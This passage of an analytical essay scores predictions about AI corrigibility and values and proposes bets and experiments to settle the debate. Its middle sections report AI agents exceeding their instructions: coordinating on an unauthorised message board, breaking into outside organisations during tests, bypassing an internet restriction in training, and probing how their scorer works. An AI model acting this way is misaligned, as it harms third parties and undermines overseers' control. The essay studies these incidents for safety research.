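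Kokotajlo's prediction depends on agency skills, so tests of independent work are more relevant to it than tests of puzzles and knowledge. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. On this evidence the best agents are somewhat below human level in agency, although someone who cares mainly about speed and breadth could reasonably disagree.

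### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Several incidents in 2026 are directly relevant to whether agents stayed corrigible. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

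At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into real organisations during evaluations it had configured wrongly (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run (Press Trust of India, September 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

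The accidents in evaluations are weaker evidence than they appear. Developers had asked these agents to attack something, and an agent in a badly configured exercise may not detect that a target is real. Attacking a real target is a serious mistake, but the agent may only have been wrong about what it was attacking. The incident in the training run is harder to explain this way, since the agent got round a limit on what it was allowed to do.

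*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes controlled simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute that allow a rough comparison between two models. With OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. The gap could mean that Astra is less corrigible, but some of it may come from ability, because the figures count completed attacks. Sol could have been just as willing to attack and failed more often.

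### What the agents seemed to be after

METR concluded in its August report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. This differs from a treacherous turn, because it would be strange for an AI that had been biding its time to reveal itself just to learn how it was being scored.

The motive has more in common with Bostrom's story about the sponsor, in which the AI reaches its goal in a way nobody had considered. Developers want an agent to be good at a task, but they train it with a score. An agent that has learned to care about scores has a reason to find out what produces them, and could leave the test environment to do so even if it has no interest in power. If this is what happened, training gave the agents a fairly general concern that nobody intended, which could count as a value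 even though most definitions put these systems below human level.

This reading is uncertain because METR said only what the motive seemed to be, and agents' written reasoning can misrepresent what drives them. Kokotajlo thought earlier examples in which models' reasoning suggested that they wanted reward were nowhere near enough to show that they wanted reward, or anything else. He asked for many more examples from different models in different settings, along with experiments that removed parts of the set-up to see what changed. He does think that current reasoning models really are thinking aloud, like a child who counts on her fingers, but he expects this to become less true as models improve.

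It is also unclear whether the motive came from the model itself or from the agents' interaction. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, and those that did were reading one another's messages. An interest in the scorer could have started with a few agents and spread. If so, agents working alone might not have shown it, and calling it a standing preference of the model would be misleading. Researchers could test this by giving single agents the same task without the board.

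### Scoring the predictions about corrigibility

Whether the incidents are evidence for or against Barnett's and Kokotajlo's predictions depends on whether today's agents have human-level agency and whether exceeding their instructions counts as a severe failure of corrigibility.

| | Agents are below human-level agency | Agents have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| The incidents are severe failures | Counts against both | Fits Kokotajlo, counts against Barnett |
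| The incidents are not severe failures | Fits both | Fits Barnett, counts against Kokotajlo |

Barnett's prediction about shutdown has held up so far. Strictly defined, corrigibility means accepting correction, and nothing in these accounts shows that agents fought to stay running. OpenAI could stop the training run in September. Barnett also predicted that people would still be able to shut down GPT-5 or GPT-6 without resistance if it passed a proper test of situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. Nobody in the thread said which test would count, so that prediction remains open even though both models now exist. In the game that Mikaelson and colleagues designed, some models gave up points when threatened with shutdown, but disliking shutdown in a game is very different from resisting it.

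Barnett also claimed more broadly that AI systems generally carry out people's intentions, and the incidents are evidence against this. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and GPT-4 had given little sign that its successors would. Barnett had argued that GPT-4's good behaviour was evidence that alignment would be easier than people thought. By the same reasoning, worse behaviour in more agentic models is evidence that it will be harder, even if he can reply that these were a few failures among a vast number of ordinary tasks. People who dismissed GPT-4 as the wrong kind of system also need to explain why the 2026 agents are the right kind.

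The incidents fit Kokotajlo's general expectation that trouble would come with agency. They fit his timing less well, because serious problems appeared while agents still needed a good deal of human help. That was early enough for developers to pause training and delay a release, which is better than he feared. But he called his prediction tentative, and a much worse failure could still come when AI reaches human level. Barnett's four-year period also runs until about 2028, so neither prediction has been proven wrong yet.

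### Ruthenis's thousandfold prediction

Ruthenis had made a bolder claim at the end of 2023. He wrote that developers could scale language models up a thousandfold under the current training setup without the models developing agency or ending the world. He did expect lesser harms, including people releasing partly autonomous programs that would cause economic or political chaos. He also expected the big AI companies to move on from language models eventually, because he thought scaling alone would not produce AGI.

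Whether Ruthenis was right depends on what "the current training setup" includes. In 2023, developers mainly trained models on text and then on human feedback. They now also use reinforcement learning in simulated working environments, where an agent takes many actions and gets a score. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused the riskier environments of this kind for several weeks. If these environments are a new setup, the condition in Ruthenis's prediction no longer holds and events can't refute it. If they are more training for the same sort of network, language models have developed agency and he was wrong about that part. The other part of his prediction has held so far, but almost nobody predicted that the world would have ended by now.

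The evidence counts more clearly against his account of how the change would come. He expected agency to require a different approach, but developers achieved much of it by training language models further and giving them tools. He deserves some credit for warning, in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, that a developer might make a small change to a language model and keep assuming it was safe, without noticing that the change had removed the reason it was safe. Someone who trusted the 2026 agents because GPT-4 had been harmless would have made roughly that error.

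He had also imagined the danger as a plan hidden inside a network. Much of what happened in July took place in writing, on a board whose messages investigators could later read, which is closer to the written planning Greenblatt described. An agent may therefore not need hidden planning to do real damage.

Recent results in mathematics also bear on Ruthenis's claim that language models can't found new fields of science. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If the results hold up, they go well beyond what he seemed to expect from such systems, though proving hundreds of theorems in existing fields isn't the same as founding a new one.

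## How can the disagreement be turned into forecasts or bets?

The predictions of Barnett, Kokotajlo and Ruthenis are hard to score because nobody wrote down in advance what would count as being wrong. To make a bet, two people who expect different outcomes must first agree on a resolution criterion, which is a written rule for deciding who was right.

People can bet on the developmental claim, that values in fact appear only at about the human level, once they agree on a test for values. The claim's defender loses the bet if a weaker system passes. People can also bet on the evidential claim, that nobody can detect values in weaker systems, or that any values found there are no evidence about the values of later systems. Someone who believes this should expect a current model's preferences to be useless for predicting what its successors choose.

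No bet can settle the conceptual claim, that nothing below human level could count as having values. Two people could agree about everything a chatbot will do over the next ten years and still disagree about whether any of it amounts to valuing something. A bet on what most philosophers will say in a 2030 survey would show only what philosophers think. Bets can settle part of the practical claim, that the values of weaker systems don't matter. People can bet on whether a model's preferences will skew the advice it gives investors, but not on how much money investors must lose before the skew matters.

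Trying to write a bet can also show that the two sides make the same predictions. If a defender of the threshold view and a defender of the graded view list twenty experiments and agree on the probability of every result, they probably disagree only about what to call a value.

### What gets in the way

The two sides may expect the same observations until AI reaches human level, as Kokotajlo suspected he and Barnett did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that AI will end the world, had similar trouble finding a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that they had looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

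Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of very powerful AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI announced gold-medal results, and a commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the outcome.

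The question was clear, but it was only loosely related to what they disagreed about. Christiano had said from the start that the answer wouldn't reveal much about deep facts of intelligence, and afterwards one commenter had lost track of which views it was meant to test. A bet about values could easily have the same problem. People could bet on how often a model makes circular choices, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A, but someone who thinks a consistent ranking is not yet a value could lose that bet without being wrong about whether the model has values.

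People can also redefine "human level" after making a bet, and even honest bettors can disagree about whether AI has reached it. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts about AGI, defined as a system that "matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks". Respondents still found the term ambiguous. One took "almost all" to mean 99 percent of jobs in the United States. Another pointed out that it was unclear whether a system had to be able to do the jobs or actually be doing them in the economy.

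Naming an existing model in the bet is safer than naming a capability level. Both sides can agree today that a certain model is below human level, and if they keep a downloaded copy, its parameters will be the same in three years. This also stops a developer from training a new model to pass or fail the test once the bet is public.

An event can also happen in a way neither side had in mind. Christiano made a separate forecast about the Olympiad's hardest problem, and commenters replied that some problems that are very hard for students are easy for a program that works through the algebra by brute force. Similarly, a model might pass a test for values because something in the prompt indicated what to do.

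Long bets tie up money too. One trader's bets lowered the probability in a public market on the Olympiad question from 58 to 40 percent, but the trader expected the money to be stuck for a long time. If few people are willing to tie up their money that long, a long-term market can stay badly priced.

### Paying the pessimist first

Another problem is that someone who expects a catastrophe can't collect on a bet if she is right. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays her at the start, and she pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

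Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. The world also counts as not having ended if everyone seems to be alive and nobody definitely knows of an AGI, even if someone argues that an AGI is deceiving us.

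A bet about values could use a similar clause. Both sides could agree that the result stands even if someone later argues that the model was only playing a character.

The bet is weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than it seems. It works like a loan at 5.5 percent above inflation, because $100 growing at that rate for 13 years becomes about $200. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 from a bank at 2 percent above inflation, he would owe only about $129 in 2030, and, as with the bet, he wouldn't have to repay it if the world ended. The bank loan would be better for him however likely he thought doom was. For Caplan, the bet beats any savings account that pays less than 5.5 percent above inflation, since the end of the world would wipe out his savings too. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments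 how it differed from any other loan.

Yudkowsky said that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his own, so Yudkowsky wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. Caplan later reported in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colburn was the first person besides Yudkowsky to accept such a bet with him.

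Prepayment is necessary only when one side would win in a disaster, and most questions about the values of current models aren't like that. A commenter on Caplan's post described a smaller bet that may be a better template. In 2008 the commenter paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. This is close to a bet about what happens above a capability threshold. But the commenter doesn't get the $10 back if nobody builds such an AI, so it is also a bet about whether anyone will. Returning the stake in that case would separate the two questions.

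### A worked example

Suppose both sides agree on a test for values and on a list of models below human level. A defender of the graded view thinks there is a 60 percent chance that at least one of these models will pass by the end of 2027, and a defender of the threshold view puts the chance at 10 percent. An observer who gives the two views even odds can use Bayes' rule to work out how each result should change her confidence in the graded view:

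If a model passes: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

If none passes: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.31

A pass shifts her estimate more than a failure does because a pass is six times as likely on the graded view as on the threshold view, whereas a failure is only 2.25 times as likely on the threshold view as on the graded view. If she had started at 20 percent for the graded view, she would end at 60 percent after a pass and 10 percent after a failure.

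The two sides can also trade a contract that pays $100 if a model passes. The graded side thinks the contract is worth $60 and the threshold side thinks it is worth $10, so both expect to gain at any price in between. If the graded side buys it from the threshold side for $35, each expects to gain $25.

They can keep score without money by using the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability given to the event − outcome)²

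The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect their best average score if they report what they believe.

| | A model passes | No model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's confidence in the graded view (from 50%) | 86% | 31% |
| Graded side's Brier score | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Threshold side's Brier score | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Graded side's result on the contract | gains $65 | loses $35 |
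| Threshold side's result on the contract | loses $65 | gains $35 |

Both sides have to state their probabilities before the result is known. If a model passed and the threshold side then persuaded the observer that it had given this a 40 percent chance all along, she would move only to 60 percent.

One result could also be luck, so it helps to have several questions. If each side kept its own probability of a pass across three independent tests, and models passed two of them, the odds would be 6 × 6 × 4/9, or 16 to 1, in favour of the graded view. But three tests of the same model would not be independent, so they would justify a smaller change in the odds.

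If both sides gave the event a 30 percent chance, the observer would stay at even odds between the two views whether or not a model passed. Both sides would get the same Brier score, 0.49 if a model passed and 0.09 if none did, and they could not agree on a bet that both expected to gain from.

### Four model questions

The questions below are examples of possible bets, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation. Before each test, the two sides would agree on a statistician to apply the written rule, and that person's decision would be final. Both sides would measure capability with the 2025 version of Hendrycks and colleagues' test, on which 100 percent means human level.

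| Question | System | What counts as yes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a model work harder for outcomes it ranks high? | DeepSeek V3.2, if it scores below 70% | In 2,300 blind comparisons, its work for high-ranked outcomes wins more than half of those with a winner, and the 95% interval lies above 50% | End of 2027 |
| Do a model's preferences predict what it does when nobody asks it to choose? | DeepSeek V3.2 running as a software agent, if it scores below 70% | Over 100 queues of 40 equally long and urgent jobs, it tends to do the jobs it rated higher first (average correlation of at least 0.3) | End of 2027 |
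| Do preferences carry over to a more capable model? | Three developers' current best models and their successors, if each successor scores at least 10 points higher | On average, the old model's ranking predicts its successor's choices at least 5 points better than other developers' old models do | End of 2028 |
| Does extra effort for preferred outcomes appear suddenly near human level? | At least 20 models, including three that score 90% or more | A curve with a jump between 80% and 100% predicts the results of held-out models better than a straight line | End of 2031; stakes returned if too few models qualify |

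Real bets offer other ways to choose terms and judges. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* takes most of its conditions from an existing question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and names someone to decide any dispute. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI changes the world economy dramatically enough by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself decides whether the conditions plausibly came true. If a defender of the threshold view judged her own bet and ruled against herself, others on her side would find the result hard to dismiss, but her opponent would have to trust her a great deal.

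The effort question uses a design adapted from Zhou and Ackerman. They found that telling models to try harder reliably improved essays, grant abstracts and incident reports in all seven models, but improved translations in only four, so the bet would leave out translation. DeepSeek V3.2 would also have to improve when told to try harder. Otherwise, finding no difference in effort could just mean that the test can't detect one. If the high-ranked side truly wins 55 percent of comparisons that have a winner, researchers need about 1,050 such comparisons for a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect. More than half of the original comparisons were ties, so the total needed is 2,300.

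The terms should also state whether quality or effort counts. Nahum and colleagues rated effort separately from qualities such as completeness, since high effort can still produce poor work.

If the answer is yes, a defender of the threshold view could say that the model took the sponsor's plans as a hint about how much the user cared. To guard against this, researchers could use outcomes that DeepSeek V3.2 ranks high and another model ranks low, and check whether each model writes better for the outcomes it prefers. If the answer is no, a defender of the graded view could say that a good translator works equally hard for clients she dislikes. Zhou and Ackerman did not find that DeepSeek V3.2 or the other models wrote better for outcomes they preferred, so both sides might now give a yes only a 10 percent chance. In that case, they should pick another question.

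In the queue question, nobody asks the agent which job it prefers, so a yes would be harder to explain as play-acting. But the agent might have learned from human writing which jobs people usually do first. Researchers could reduce this worry by having other models predict what people would do, then checking whether the agent's own ratings predict its choices better. A no would not rule out preferences, because training might have taught the agent to take jobs in the order they arrived even if it disliked some of them.

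The question about successors tests the evidential claim. It compares predictions across developers because different models' rankings have become more alike, so almost any old model might predict a new one fairly well. If the answer is yes, someone who agrees with Ruthenis could reply that the successor is just another language model and is no evidence about a general intelligence. If the answer is no, a defender of the graded view could accept that training had replaced the old model's values and still hold that view.

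The question about a sudden change is the most direct test of the developmental claim, but it may never resolve. If it resolves yes, a defender of the graded view could say that gradual progress sometimes looks sudden. Suppose that working harder for an outcome takes ten steps, such as noticing the prize, connecting it with the task and revising the draft. If models improve from getting each step right 80 percent of the time to 95 percent, their chance of completing all ten rises from 11 percent to 60 percent. If the question resolves no, a defender of the threshold view could say that models scoring 90 percent were still below human level, so both sides should agree beforehand on what score counts as human level.

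### Existing forecasts

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in fields including digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting on a closely related subject, consciousness and welfare rather than values. They defined a digital mind as "any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience" and told respondents to count only those with a roughly human or greater capacity for welfare. That excludes a system with a mind like a dog's, the kind of case that best supports the graded view.

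One question was "What's the likelihood that the first digital minds are created before creating AGI?" The median of 64 responses was 27.5 percent and the mean was 30.7 percent. These low figures don't necessarily mean that respondents think minds require general intelligence, because the question also covered the possibility that nobody ever creates a digital mind. The median chance that someone eventually will was 73 percent. A respondent who gave both median answers would think that, if digital minds ever arrive, there is about a 38 percent chance that they come before AGI. Some respondents also expected AGI soon and were less sure when digital minds would arrive, so they could expect AGI first without thinking that a digital mind requires it.

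In the survey, the median probability that digital minds would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The median probability that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience was 10 percent. That is well below what one might expect if Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments had persuaded most experts, but some respondents said they had hardly thought about the question. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

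The survey has no question about whether an AI system will have values or preferences, or whether these require human-level capability. The public market on the Olympiad doesn't help either, because it was about mathematical ability.

Caviola and Saad based respondents' pay partly on how accurately they guessed the median answer that others in their field would give about digital minds by 2040, because there is no agreed way to check whether a computer has experiences. AI research and policy experts guessed 32 percent on average, but their actual median was 50 percent. The group of philosophers, scientists and social scientists guessed 33 percent, and their actual median was 35 percent. A survey about values could use the same method, although it would test how well respondents know their colleagues' opinions rather than whether chatbots have values.

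### Bets and adversarial collaborations

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together. They can preregister it by recording the method and planned analysis before they collect any data. Each side can also record what results it expects and which results would change its mind.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the dangers of AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12 percent. Together, the participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would probably change their beliefs the most. But their views changed only modestly during the project, and their different expectations for the next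 few years explained little of the disagreement. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) presents the research as an exploration of the method's limits.

A similar calculation can help people choose questions about values. In the worked example, an observer at even odds thinks there is a 35 percent chance of a pass. A pass would raise her confidence in the graded view by 36 points and a failure would lower it by 19, an average change of about 25 points. If both sides gave the event a 30 percent chance, the outcome would not change her confidence.

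Bets require fewer resources than collaborations and can use other people's experiments. They also produce a clear winner, but luck, interest rates or a wish to hedge can make it hard to tell what anyone believed. The loser may not change their mind. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the other party to the bet asked how winning such bets could get people to update their beliefs.

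A collaboration takes more work, but it makes both sides argue about controls before either knows the results. This is especially useful for questions about values, because many experimental results so far have more than one plausible explanation. For example, Zhou and Ackerman tested only language models. In a joint study, the two sides could add a human comparison and agree beforehand on what it would mean if people also wrote no better for outcomes they preferred.

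They could also give probabilities for each possible result of a preregistered experiment and compare their Brier scores afterwards. Before anyone tested a model's successor, a defender of the evidential claim would have to say how badly she expects the old model's preferences to predict the successor's choices.
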